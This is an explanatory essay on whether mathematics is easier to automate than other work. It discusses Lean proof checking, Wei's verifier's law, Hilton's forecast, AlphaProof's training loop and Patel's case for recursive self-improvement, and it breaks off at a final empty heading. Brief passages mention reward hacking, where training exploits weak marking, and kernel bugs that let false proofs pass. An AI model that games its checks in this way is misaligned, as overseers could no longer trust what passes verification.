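# Is Mathematics Easier to Automate than Other Work?

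## What the claim says and how a proof is checked by computer

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, while people still do most office work. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the most popular proof-checking software, certified the proof as correct. That same month, people were still doing the accounts, answering suppliers and attending meetings, often with an AI model's help. The contrast suggests that mathematics may be easier to automate than other work, but it may also be that mathematics was only automated first, received more effort, or had just one of its parts automated.

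### Four meanings of "easier"

To automate a task is to have a machine do it to the standard of a competent professional, without a person doing the substance of it. Someone who calls mathematics easier to automate than, say, bookkeeping could mean any of four things:

1. Machines did it at an earlier date.
2. Getting machines to do it took less money and research effort.
3. Machines can do a larger share of the whole activity.
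4. When a mathematical task and a bookkeeping task cost skilled people the same effort, the mathematical one takes less machine effort.

A field can pass one of these tests and fail another. Chess was automated early. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, long before a program could hold a conversation. But the win was expensive, since it followed some four decades of research and IBM designed special chips for it.

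The more obscure of the thousands of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős followed the opposite pattern. Problem 728 was still open three decades after he died in 1996. In January 2026 two enthusiasts in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, got a solution from a publicly available chatbot, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. The solution came late and was cheap, at least if one leaves out what OpenAI spent on building the chatbot. It is hard to decide whether a comparison of costs should include that spending, because one general model serves many fields and there is no rule for dividing its cost among them.

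Machines connect practically all telephone calls, so this work passes the test of share. But it fails the test of cost, because the telephone companies spent most of a century replacing their exchanges to automate it.

A task can also take machines little effort and still be a small share of mathematicians' work. Formalization means translating informal mathematics into a language that a computer can check, and it used to be very slow. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years of human labour. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorems differ and days don't measure how much computing was used, so the two figures don't give an exact ratio, but formalization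 has clearly become faster. Yet if machines did all the formalizing and nothing else, mathematicians' working weeks would hardly change, because most mathematicians have never formalized anything.

### What a mathematician does all day

A research mathematician chooses questions, makes definitions, forms conjectures, proves them, checks proofs and explains the results to other people, seldom in that order.

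Choosing what to study and how to define it leaves considerable room for taste. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, the Fields medallist Akshay Venkatesh points out that any piece of mathematics can be formulated in infinitely many ways, and that human values govern the choice among them. Conjectures often begin when someone notices a pattern. The same article describes how five mathematicians in 2025 used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, to search for large values of a quantity that arises in the study of shuffled cards. When they studied the resulting program, they noticed that certain families of shuffles form high-dimensional cubes. They had not been looking for cubes, and the observation led to a new question.

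Checking can be most of the work. In the autumn of 2025, Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, spent about 12 hours over three days getting a proof about a 1983 optimization method from ChatGPT. The model kept producing wrong proofs that contained some correct steps, and Ryu had to identify those steps and feed them back to it. Models have improved a great deal since then. People also work on explaining the proofs that language models find. Wouter van Doorn, who works on Erdős problems alongside a job in customer service, rewrites such proofs to make them simpler and more general.

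In the debate about automation, "mathematics" usually means only one of these activities, proving, and sometimes checking as well. Someone gives a model a well-scoped problem, meaning one with a precise statement and a clear test of success, and the model returns a proof. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) says specifically that AI has become "remarkably good at" proving theorems. Headlines tend to leave out the restriction to proving, and some mathematicians object that proof is a small part of their subject.

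### A formal proof, line by line

An informal proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, we can say that if a = 2s and b = 2t, then a + b = 2(s + t). Readers accept this at once, but they have to supply for themselves what "even" means, that s + t is also a whole number, and that the terms of a sum can be regrouped.

A formal proof is written in a precise language and leaves no gaps for the reader to fill, so a computer can check every step, down to the rules of logic and the axioms. The program that checks it is called a proof assistant. The most widely used among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Lean comes with a shared library, Mathlib, which has nearly 300,000 theorems by Hales's count. A new proof can cite any of them instead of starting from the axioms.

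The following proof adapts a beginners' example from ZIB (2024), the Zuse Institute Berlin:

```
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_evens
    (a : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (b : ℤ) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hb
  use s + t
  rw [hs, ht]
  ring
```

The part before `:= by` is the statement that if two integers a and b are even, then a + b is even. The symbol ℤ means the set of integers, and `ha` and `hb` are labels for the assumptions that a and b are even. Lean checks only that the statement makes sense, for instance that "even" is a property integers can have and that a and b can be added. Everything after `:= by` is the proof.

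Mathlib defines an even number as one of the form r + r, so the assumption `ha` means "there is an integer r with a = r + r". The first `obtain` line names that integer s and records the equation a = s + s as `hs`. Lean checks that `ha` asserts that something exists, so the line would fail if the assumption were "a is greater than 3". The second `obtain` line does the same for b and t.

Now the goal is to find an integer r with a + b = r + r. The line `use s + t` proposes one. Lean tests that s + t is an integer, and what remains to prove is a + b = (s + t) + (s + t). The `rw` line, short for "rewrite", puts s + s in place of a and t + t in place of b. Lean tests that the two recorded equations permit the exchange and that a and b do occur in the goal. That leaves

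(s + s) + (t + t) = (s + t) + (s + t),

which `ring`, a procedure for algebraic identities, derives from the ordinary laws of addition and multiplication. If the author had proposed s + t + 1 by mistake, the two sides would differ by 2, no derivation would exist, and Lean would reject the proof at this line.

The lines above are instructions for building a much longer derivation in which every use of a rule is explicit. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, then checks that derivation. It would reject a false theorem produced by a bug in `ring`, but a bug in the kernel itself could let one through. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how AI models became good at finding kernel bugs in 2026 and how a short spike of them came to light. The standard precaution is to export the derivation and run it through several checkers written by different people, on the assumption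 that they will not all have the same bug. Breitner built another checker, which comes with a formal proof of its own correctness.

For the even numbers, all this takes moments. Larger proofs need more computing power. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, describes a check of the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem that ran out of memory and needed a borrowed machine with 96 cores. Even that is very little compared with the months or years that referees can spend on a long informal proof. Proving a formal statement is one of the clearest examples of a checkable task, meaning one whose result a person or, better, a program can judge right or wrong cheaply, quickly and reliably.

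### What the checker leaves untested

Lean tests whether a proof establishes a statement. According to the Lean reference manual, Lean can show that the statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

The proof in the nine lines above still passes if ℤ is changed to ℚ, the set of fractions, but the theorem becomes worthless. Every fraction is the sum of two equal halves, so every fraction is even under Mathlib's definition.

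Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The obvious way to write this in Lean, as a statement about all natural numbers, is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well formed. People soon notice this kind of error because they can't prove a false statement. Errors cause more trouble when they produce a statement that is true but much easier to prove than the intended one.

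That happened with Erdős Problem 124, which asks, roughly, when every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of a few fixed numbers. In late November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the problem to Aristotle, an AI system from the start-up Harmonic, which produced a proof in Lean within hours. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked on the Lean community's chat forum whether this was a big deal. Buzzard replied that before anyone went crazy, somebody who cared about Erdős problems should confirm that the statement was correct.

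The suspicion was correct. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes a comment in which Terence Tao explained that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis. Without it, the problem follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. (If an increasing list of whole numbers starts at 1, and each later number is at most 1 more than the sum of all those before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of distinct members of the list.) Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found a short proof. The proof was valid, and Alexeev believed that the Lean version matched the wording on the website where Thomas Bloom collects Erdős's problems, or was even a little stronger. The mistake was in what Erdős wrote, so no proof assistant could have caught it. Bloom spends a good deal of effort working out the most sensible version of problems that Erdős stated ambiguously.

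Someone still has to read the statement, and how much reading that takes varies enormously. The Riemann hypothesis required almost none, because experts had long since vetted a formal statement of it in Mathlib. The Lean and Mathlib communities only had to confirm, with two independent tools, that Alpöge's theorem had the same statement. Far more reading is needed for the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, which the company Axiom Math formalized in October 2026. Xena reports that about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and that the post's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them with care. Formal code can also state something other than the result a reader expects. OpenAI released a large batch of mathematics papers the same month, 290 of them with Lean code, and in about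 38 of those the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" would wrongly conclude that the main theorem had been checked.

### Training on checkable rewards

A proof checker can also help train the model that writes proofs. In training on checkable rewards, a form of reinforcement learning, a model tries many problems, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training strengthens whatever led to the answers that passed. The program can be Lean, a comparison with a known numerical answer, or a set of software tests. The magazine Asterisk describes how Google DeepMind used this method for AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. A language model translated mathematics from prose into Lean, and Lean rejected every invalid proof. Some translations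 missed the meaning of the original, but AlphaProof could learn from those too, because a mistranslated statement can still have a valid proof.

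## The case that mathematics is easier because answers can be checked

AlphaProof could train on tens of millions of problems because a program checked its work. People who expect mathematics to be easier to automate than other work, and not just to be automated first, base their case mostly on this kind of checking. It lets an AI system practise a task millions of times, whereas on tasks whose results a program can't check, the system mostly has to imitate people.

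### Verifier's law

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), begins by observing that many tasks take much longer to do than to check. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers, however, takes about as much work to check as to do. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

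Wei, an AI researcher, proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. The law applies to the extent that a task has five properties:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Computers can check many solutions at the same time.
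4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The check ranks solutions from better to worse.

Proving a formal statement has every property on this list except the fifth. Lean determines whether a proof is valid, usually in moments if the proof is short, and thousands of computers can run it at once. It lacks the fifth property because Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, with no partial credit. Wei thinks this matters little, because averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems gives a graded score.

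People can also make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Once someone has written an answer key for a competition, or a good set of tests for a program, every later attempt is easy to mark. Mathlib is work of this kind on a very large scale.

As evidence for the law, Wei points out that almost all popular AI benchmarks of the past decade were easy to check, and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as Wei himself says, benchmarks that are hard to check are less likely to become popular. That leaves few of them for comparison. His explanation of why the law should hold is more convincing. Each check provides some information about how to adjust the network during training, so fast and reliable checks allow many well-informed adjustments.

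Andrej Karpathy, one of the founders of OpenAI, reaches a similar conclusion in *Verifiability* (2025) by comparing AI with earlier computing. In the 1980s, the best way to predict whether computers would take over a task was to ask whether someone could write exact rules for it, as with typing or bookkeeping. Training a neural network requires no such rules, only a way to score the results. Karpathy therefore asks whether an AI system can practise the task. It can if each attempt can start afresh, many attempts are practical, and they can be scored automatically. Otherwise, progress has to come from imitating people or from abilities that happen to carry over from other training.

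Karpathy names mathematics and code among the tasks where AI advances fast. Creative and strategic work lags, as do tasks that combine knowledge of the world with context and common sense. His list of fast-moving tasks also includes getting people to spend more time watching videos. A company can count those minutes automatically, and the training requires only that kind of measurement, not an answer that is true or false. In a review of 2025 that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy wrote that training on checkable rewards had become a major standard stage in building language models.

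### Hilton's argument

Wei and Karpathy make general claims about training. Jacob Hilton, who works on the theory of AI alignment, gives the most detailed argument about mathematics in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, a post written after AI models had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Hilton begins with supervision, the training signal that indicates which outputs were good. He argues that where a program can easily supply this signal, it has taken relatively little research to build AI that outperforms every human. His precedents are board games and video games. In chess or Go, the rules determine who has won, so no expert has to judge the play. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and reinforcing what led to wins, and it reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and the Japanese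 game shogi.

Chess is an example of "little research" only in the case of AlphaZero, which used one learning method for all three games. Deep Blue followed some four decades of work, and its makers put in much of its chess knowledge by hand. The precedent therefore supports a fairly narrow claim, that once a general learning method exists, applying it to another activity that a program can score takes little further research.

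Mathematics also lacks the well-matched opponent that a program always has when it plays a board game against itself. That opponent improves whenever the program does, but theorems don't get harder as a program gets better at proving them. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the paper that describes AlphaProof, add that every game of chess starts from the same position, whereas a system learning mathematics needs a vast and varied supply of problems to start from. Hilton acknowledges this kind of bottleneck, but thinks it tends to be easier to overcome than a lack of supervision.

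The obvious source of training problems is those that people have already solved, since a program can compare a model's answers with the published ones. Hilton objects that to get well past human level, a system has to learn from solutions that people could not have produced, and so could not have published. A model trained only on solved problems might still beat people at some new ones, for instance by combining knowledge from more fields than any one person has mastered, but there would be no published answers to check its work against during training. Hilton thought this lack of published solutions might slow progress for a while.

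A proof checker can check proofs that are too long for a human referee. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of Lean, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Levent Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that it came to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Proof checkers could check the Lean version, although no referee could have checked the one written for human readers.

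Hilton thought that two further ingredients, with enough computing power, would probably be sufficient for superhuman mathematics, and that both were within reach. One is automatic problem generation. The problems must be diverse enough to cover most of the mathematics that people care about, and their difficulty must rise in steps small enough for a system to learn from them. The other is reliable translation from informal to formal mathematics. If the marking has weaknesses, training will reinforce answers that exploit them rather than solve the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Hilton found it hard to see how purely informal marking could keep up as the problems became harder, or how a purely formal system could capture mathematicians' sense of which problems are interesting.

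One commenter disagreed about informal marking, arguing that mathematicians mostly got better at proving things by checking informal proofs, and that AI systems might do the same if they became reliable enough readers. Hilton agreed that this was possible in principle, but he considered machine learning less robust than people and noted that AI was already more proficient with proof assistants than most mathematicians.

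Business tasks are different because feedback is slow and expensive. If an AI model manages a shop, no program can check at the end of the day whether it made good decisions. The results take months to appear, and they also depend on the weather and competitors. Hilton expects AI to improve at such tasks anyway, partly because training on checkable tasks carries over to some extent. Where that improvement is too slow and the task is valuable, companies will eventually pay to collect the feedback. But setting that up could take several years, while mathematics already has nearly everything in place. He therefore finds it plausible that broad automation will lag behind mathematics by two to five years or more.

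Hilton's forecast concerns "vastly superhuman" mathematical AI. He means, roughly, a system that can take a problem and produce a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours if a human mathematician could have found an informal one in about ten years. He called this a serious possibility within 4 to 8 years, leaving aside catastrophes, coordinated slowdowns and the chance that AI would speed up AI research itself. Such a system might exist for several years while AI still did worse than people at most white-collar jobs.

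He also doubted that AI would be automating more than a few percent of the economy by 2033. One reason was that AI companies' revenue was only around 0.01% of world output. OpenAI projected that its own revenue would grow tenfold in four years, but even if the industry did that twice in a row, it would reach only about 1%. This is some evidence about how fast businesses will buy AI, but very little evidence about which tasks are hard for it. About a year later, Hilton wrote in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* that if anything he had underestimated the pace of progress in mathematics.

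### One training loop from start to finish

Newer systems have overtaken AlphaProof, but Hubert and colleagues describe its training in enough detail to follow it step by step.

Its core is a neural network with 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Google DeepMind first trained the network to predict text in a large collection of code and mathematics, and then to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib. After this training, the network could write Lean, though not very well.

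About 1 million informal problems were translated into Lean, usually in many different versions, which produced about 80 million formal problems. For 50 typical Olympiad problems, a single translation was correct 60% of the time. A program called the matchmaker then assigned each problem with a randomly chosen instruction to prove or disprove the statement. Choosing at random makes sense when many of the statements are mistranslations and nobody knows which ones are true.

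Suppose the problem is to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. The network receives the current state of the proof, as Lean displays it: a and b are even, and the goal is to show that a + b is even. It suggests possible next lines, such as the `obtain` line in the earlier example, and estimates how many more lines the proof will need. Lean runs the suggested lines, and AlphaProof discards any that produce an error. Each line that works leads to a new state, for which the network suggests further lines. This creates a tree of partial proofs, and the search mostly explores the branches that look most promising. It stops when it has a complete proof or disproof, or when it reaches its computing limit. Lean checks any finished proof once more from the beginning.

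The reward is −1 for every line. The proof of the even-number theorem has five lines after `:= by`, so it scores −5, while a roundabout twelve-line proof would score −12. Training on the finished proofs makes the network more likely to suggest the lines they contain and makes its estimates of how many lines remain more accurate. AlphaProof's developers filtered out the failed attempts, so the network learned only from successful ones and some human-written proofs from Mathlib.

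The matchmaker also makes the problems harder over time. It prioritises problems that are new or that AlphaProof solves on only some attempts. AlphaProof learns little more from problems it always solves and gets no proofs to learn from those it never solves, so the matchmaker gives both lower priority. As the network improves, it starts to solve some problems that it never could before. The difficulty therefore rises with its ability, roughly as it would for a chess program playing a steadily improving opponent.

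The main loop took about 80,000 TPU days (a TPU day is one day of work by one of Google's AI chips), and the translation took another 100,000. By the end, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past Olympiad problems with a short search, a share that earlier versions could not reach even with far longer searches.

When AlphaProof still couldn't solve a problem, it ran the same loop on variants of that problem. Another language model wrote hundreds of thousands of these variants, including simpler versions, generalizations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof solved 43.7% of 258 past Olympiad problems with 12 TPU hours of searching per problem, and 58.3% when it could use 500 TPU days per problem to work on variants. Some newer systems do much better on competition problems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent,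 that each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a notoriously hard contest for undergraduates.

AlphaProof's results also show that verifier's law is an incomplete explanation. Lean checks a proof in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, as reliably as a proof in algebra. But with its largest computing budget, AlphaProof solved about 73% of the algebra problems, 76% of the number theory problems and only 20% of the combinatorics problems. Translation into Lean was also much worse for combinatorics, with 33% of the test problems translated correctly, compared with 81% for algebra. A poor supply of training problems may therefore explain part of the gap. That explanation fits Hilton's version of the argument, in which a good checker also needs good problems.

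### One success in a thousand

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in every 1,000 attempts. It would be useless as an assistant. But if checking an attempt takes very little time or compute, the developers can let the model make 10,000 attempts, keep the ten or so that pass, and train it on those. The model then becomes more likely to take the kinds of steps that led to a proof. If its success rate rises to 1 in 100, the next 10,000 attempts produce about 100 proofs to train on instead of ten.

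The checker provides the new information, because training the model on all 10,000 attempts, good and bad, would mostly teach it to keep doing what it already does.

The checker also has to be very reliable. If only 10 of 10,000 attempts are real proofs, a checker that wrongly accepts 1% of failures would pass those 10 and about 100 false proofs, so ten out of every eleven training examples would be wrong. At a success rate of 1 in 10, the same checker would pass 1,000 real proofs and only 90 false ones. An unreliable checker therefore does the most damage on the hardest problems, which are the ones that matter for getting past human level. Lean is valuable because it accepts almost no false proofs.

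Now suppose that each check takes an expert a whole day. One expert would need about 45 working years to check 10,000 attempts and obtain ten good examples. That would be far too slow for a system like AlphaProof, which trained on 80 million problems.

When the task is to improve a shop's profits, each check might take a month. At that rate, a company with a single shop would need more than 800 years to run all 10,000 trials one after another. A company that could run them all at the same time would still get only 12 rounds of learning a year. By comparison, AlphaProof's main loop made about a million updates to the network, which 4,000 chips could do in 20 days.

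Developers avoid such bad odds even where answers are easy to check. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025), which also trained a system using Lean's proof checks, used only problems that the system had solved between 2 and 16 times in 32 tries. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would almost never qualify until training on easier problems had raised that rate.

The same approach helps when checking is slow or expensive. If half of all attempts succeed, the expert needs only about 20 days to find ten good examples. Such checks make training slower and more dependent on human examples, but they don't rule it out. A comment on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* predicts that AI will automate tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than those that are hard to check for other reasons. For example, a company can pay for a trial to test a new drug, but it is less clear what test would show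 whether a eulogy was good.

### Attempts that do no harm

People claim other advantages for mathematics besides checking. One reply to Hilton's post points out that a failed attempt at a proof usually does no harm, so one can just try again, and that this is true of very few real-world uses of AI. For example, a company whose AI repeatedly failed in negotiations with a supplier would lose that supplier.

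Being able to check answers matters for using AI as well as for training it. A system that solves 1 open problem in 100 is extremely useful if a checker rejects the other 99 attempts, whereas a payroll system that paid 1 employee in 100 correctly would be unusable. Hubert and colleagues compare formal proving to a single-player game in a perfectly simulated environment. AlphaProof can return to any earlier point in a proof and try a different step.

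Mathematical problems are also unusually self-contained. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, together with the definitions in Mathlib, fully specifies what a proof has to establish. The answer to an accountant's question may depend on an unwritten agreement that the client made with a business partner years ago.

Proving a theorem also requires nothing physical. Wei believes progress has been much faster in the digital world than in the physical one because digital attempts can follow each other quickly. Chemists have to wait for a reaction to finish, and more computers won't speed it up.

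Other work has some of these advantages too. Much programming is digital, easy to undo and possible to test automatically, so this argument implies that AI should be nearly as good at programming as at mathematics. Hilton expects this. He judged that progress in coding had been about as fast as in mathematics or a little slower, and that it had come mainly from the parts of coding that are easy to check.

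### The objection from undecidability

There is a well-known mathematical reason to doubt that mathematics will be easy to automate. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no procedure can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether it follows from a given set of axioms. A computer can go through all possible proofs in order of length, and it will eventually find a proof of the statement if one exists. If none exists, the search may go on forever, and there is no general way to know when to give up.

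In *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, the philosophers Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo (2024) build on this result, arguing that finding proofs is inherently difficult and that advances in AI won't change this. In a later summary of the paper, they add that the difficulty begins well before undecidability. Presburger arithmetic, which covers whole numbers and addition but not multiplication, has a procedure that settles every statement in it. But Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed in the 1970s that some of its short statements have no proof or disproof of a practical length.

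All of this is true, but it does not count against the view that mathematics is easier to automate than other work. The theorems rule out a single procedure that settles every statement, but mathematicians don't settle every statement either. If the shortest proof of a theorem is too long for any computer, it is also too long for a person. To automate proving, a machine only has to do what competent mathematicians do. They work on particular problems, and they choose many of them because there seems to be some hope of solving them.

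Other fields have impossibility theorems too. No procedure can tell for every computer program whether it will ever stop running, but people and AI models still write useful programs. Dean and Naibo acknowledge that in practice mathematicians face specific statements, and that their argument might come to look obsolete if machines settled enough of the questions people care about.

When Dean and Naibo wrote their summary in 2025, they could reply that this had not happened. Automation's successes up to then mostly concerned statements that some object exists, which a computer can confirm by trying candidates until it finds an example. Most famous open questions ask whether something holds for all whole numbers, which no number of examples can prove. Dean and Naibo knew of no significant question of this kind that a machine had resolved.

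The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has made this observation out of date. The hypothesis is equivalent to a certain inequality holding for every whole number, and it is on the Millennium Prize list that Dean and Naibo use as an example of significant questions. They allowed that a machine might one day settle such a question by what amounts to brute force, since it could also search through proofs. But an unguided search could not have found this proof, because even with only two options for each of its 17 million lines, there would be 2 to the power of 17 million possible proofs.

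Some open problems may still have no proof, or none short enough to find. Hilton's forecast allows for this, since he expected open problems to range in difficulty from just out of reach to impossible, and his definition of "vastly superhuman" covers only statements that a human mathematician could have settled.

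## The case that mathematics is only the first field, and others will soon follow

Hilton expects broad automation to lag behind superhuman mathematics by two to five years or more. Some people accept his explanation of why mathematics went first but expect a much shorter lag. They think checkable answers gave mathematics a head start, and AI will soon overcome the obstacles that slow it in other fields.

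Benjamin Todd, in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (2026), makes the simplest argument that other fields will soon follow mathematics. He thinks people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. AI is worse at law than at mathematics, but it is improving fast. On a set of realistic legal tasks from the company Harvey, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Todd estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check, because how easily a task can be checked is a matter of degree. The usual training methods still work when checks are slow, but they take longer.

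How much longer depends on the task, and the shop with monthly results would get only 12 rounds of learning a year. The legal results also come from tasks that someone had already found a way to mark, so we can infer little from them about work that nobody knows how to mark. Still, a rise from nothing to 16% in eight months is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI improves only at mathematics and code.

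The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects other fields to follow by a different route, without AI having to practise each job. He expects AI to automate AI research first, and the faster research to then produce AI that can learn any job.

### Patel's change of mind

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he had changed his mind, as he explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027.

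Progress in mathematics did much to persuade him. In 2023, he recalls, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. They reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and began solving open Erdős problems in early 2026. That September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and is one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems.

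This account slightly overstates how quickly AI improved. AlphaProof had already reached silver-medal standard in 2024, so Patel's description of that year fits ordinary chatbots better than the best specialised systems. The Navier–Stokes solution also took a great deal of computing. According to figures in Patel's interview *Noam Brown* (2026), 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours and used 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Patel estimates that one person thinking full time would need about 4,000 years to get through as many.

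Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, says that models do better on basically any reasoning benchmark the longer they think. But nobody wants to wait three years for one model to finish, so OpenAI has many agents think at the same time. This is less efficient, because no single agent has all the context, but it is much faster.

This method isn't specific to mathematics, which helps the case that other fields will follow. However, a benchmark question usually contains everything needed to answer it, whereas an accounting task may depend on a client's unwritten agreement, which the agents couldn't discover by thinking longer.

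### Why AI research might come next

Patel accepts that AI has advanced most in the parts of mathematics that are easiest to check, such as finding counterexamples. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI still shows little sign of asking deep questions or founding new fields. Patel replies that it solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

Patel then argues that AI research resembles the part of mathematics that AI does best. Current systems solve open problems by being extremely persistent and by connecting ideas from fields that few people know equally well. He thinks many improvements in AI research could be found this way.

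Patel also thinks that solving well-scoped problems is worth more in AI research than in mathematics. Erdős asked how many pairs of points, out of n points in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart, and in 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjectured answer. Patel thinks such questions matter mainly because they may lead to new theories, and that inventing group theory or the coordinate grid was far more important than settling any of them. Working through random conjectures may therefore do little for mathematics. But if a change to the training recipe produces a better model, AI companies will use it whether or not anyone understands why it works, so testing many possible changes could be enormously valuable.

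This explains why companies want to automate AI research, but it doesn't make the research any easier to automate. Lean can check a short proof in moments. To check a new training method, someone usually has to train a model with it, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

### Could someone have found the transformer earlier?

Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. Information from the start of a long sentence tended to fade, and the network couldn't process each word until it had finished the one before. A technique called attention lets a network draw directly on any word while it processes another. The transformer relies on attention instead of a running summary, so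 in training it can process all the words at once.

The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has a half-finished essay on how people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. According to Patel's partial summary, many researchers already knew that attention could carry information across long sequences and make it easier to spread training over many chips. If so, inventing the transformer largely meant combining known ideas.

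Most of the parts did exist. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had used attention for translation in 2014, as an addition to a network that still processed text one word at a time. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a manageable range, appeared only in 2016, so two years may be a slight overestimate. Hindsight is a bigger problem. We know which combination worked, but a researcher in 2015 would have seen many others that looked about as promising.

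An AI system might be able to try them all instead of choosing among them. The smaller version of the original transformer took 12 hours to train on eight chips, so a company with 100,000 such chips could test 12,500 ideas in models of that size in half a day. But if each test needed 10,000 chips for a week, the same number of tests would take the company 24 years. Patel's analogy with mathematics is convincing for improvements that show up in small models, but much less so for those that show up only in large ones.

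### Two objections and Patel's replies

Readers raised many objections, and Patel answered some in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Recursive self-improvement means AI speeding up the development of better AI.

A commenter called Jim, who uses AI at work every day, wrote that "this is not what I am seeing at all". Patel agreed about the present, saying that AI is still worse than people at almost everything and that a model that can solve Millennium Prize problems can't edit his videos. His forecast only requires AI to become good at AI research. It could then make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and the resulting systems would be generally capable, as people are.

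This is a good answer to Jim, since slow progress in offices can't refute someone who expects AI research to come first. But it also means the whole forecast depends on AI research. In the six years after GPT-3 came out in 2020, companies found better methods, but they also trained their models with vastly more chips and data. Automated researchers might find six years' worth of methods in one year, but they couldn't build chip factories that quickly.

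Cindy Wu, writing on X, raised a harder problem, arguing that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't cheat, and that this takes data and training environments. Wu thought Patel avoided the problem by saying that AI would automate the data as well.

Patel replied that good measures of general progress already exist. One is loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Others are how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and how fast a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. He also pointed out that good learning methods tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also works for images. They first developed reasoning models on high-school mathematics and simple code, and those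 models are now useful for many other things.

These measures would help researchers compare learning methods, but they wouldn't solve Wu's problem. A model can be excellent at predicting text and still give a client bad advice. And if a company trained its models on thousands of video games, a high score on a new game would no longer be good evidence that the models could learn a new job.

Patel has stronger evidence about data. With Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, he compared public datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data accounted for more of the progress than better designs in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do that work without being experts in law or accounting,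 so AI that automates their job could do it too. This is a good answer to Wu for pre-training, but a weaker one for later stages, where a company that wants a model to practise accounting may need an accountant to define good work.

### What a famous proof can tell us about office work

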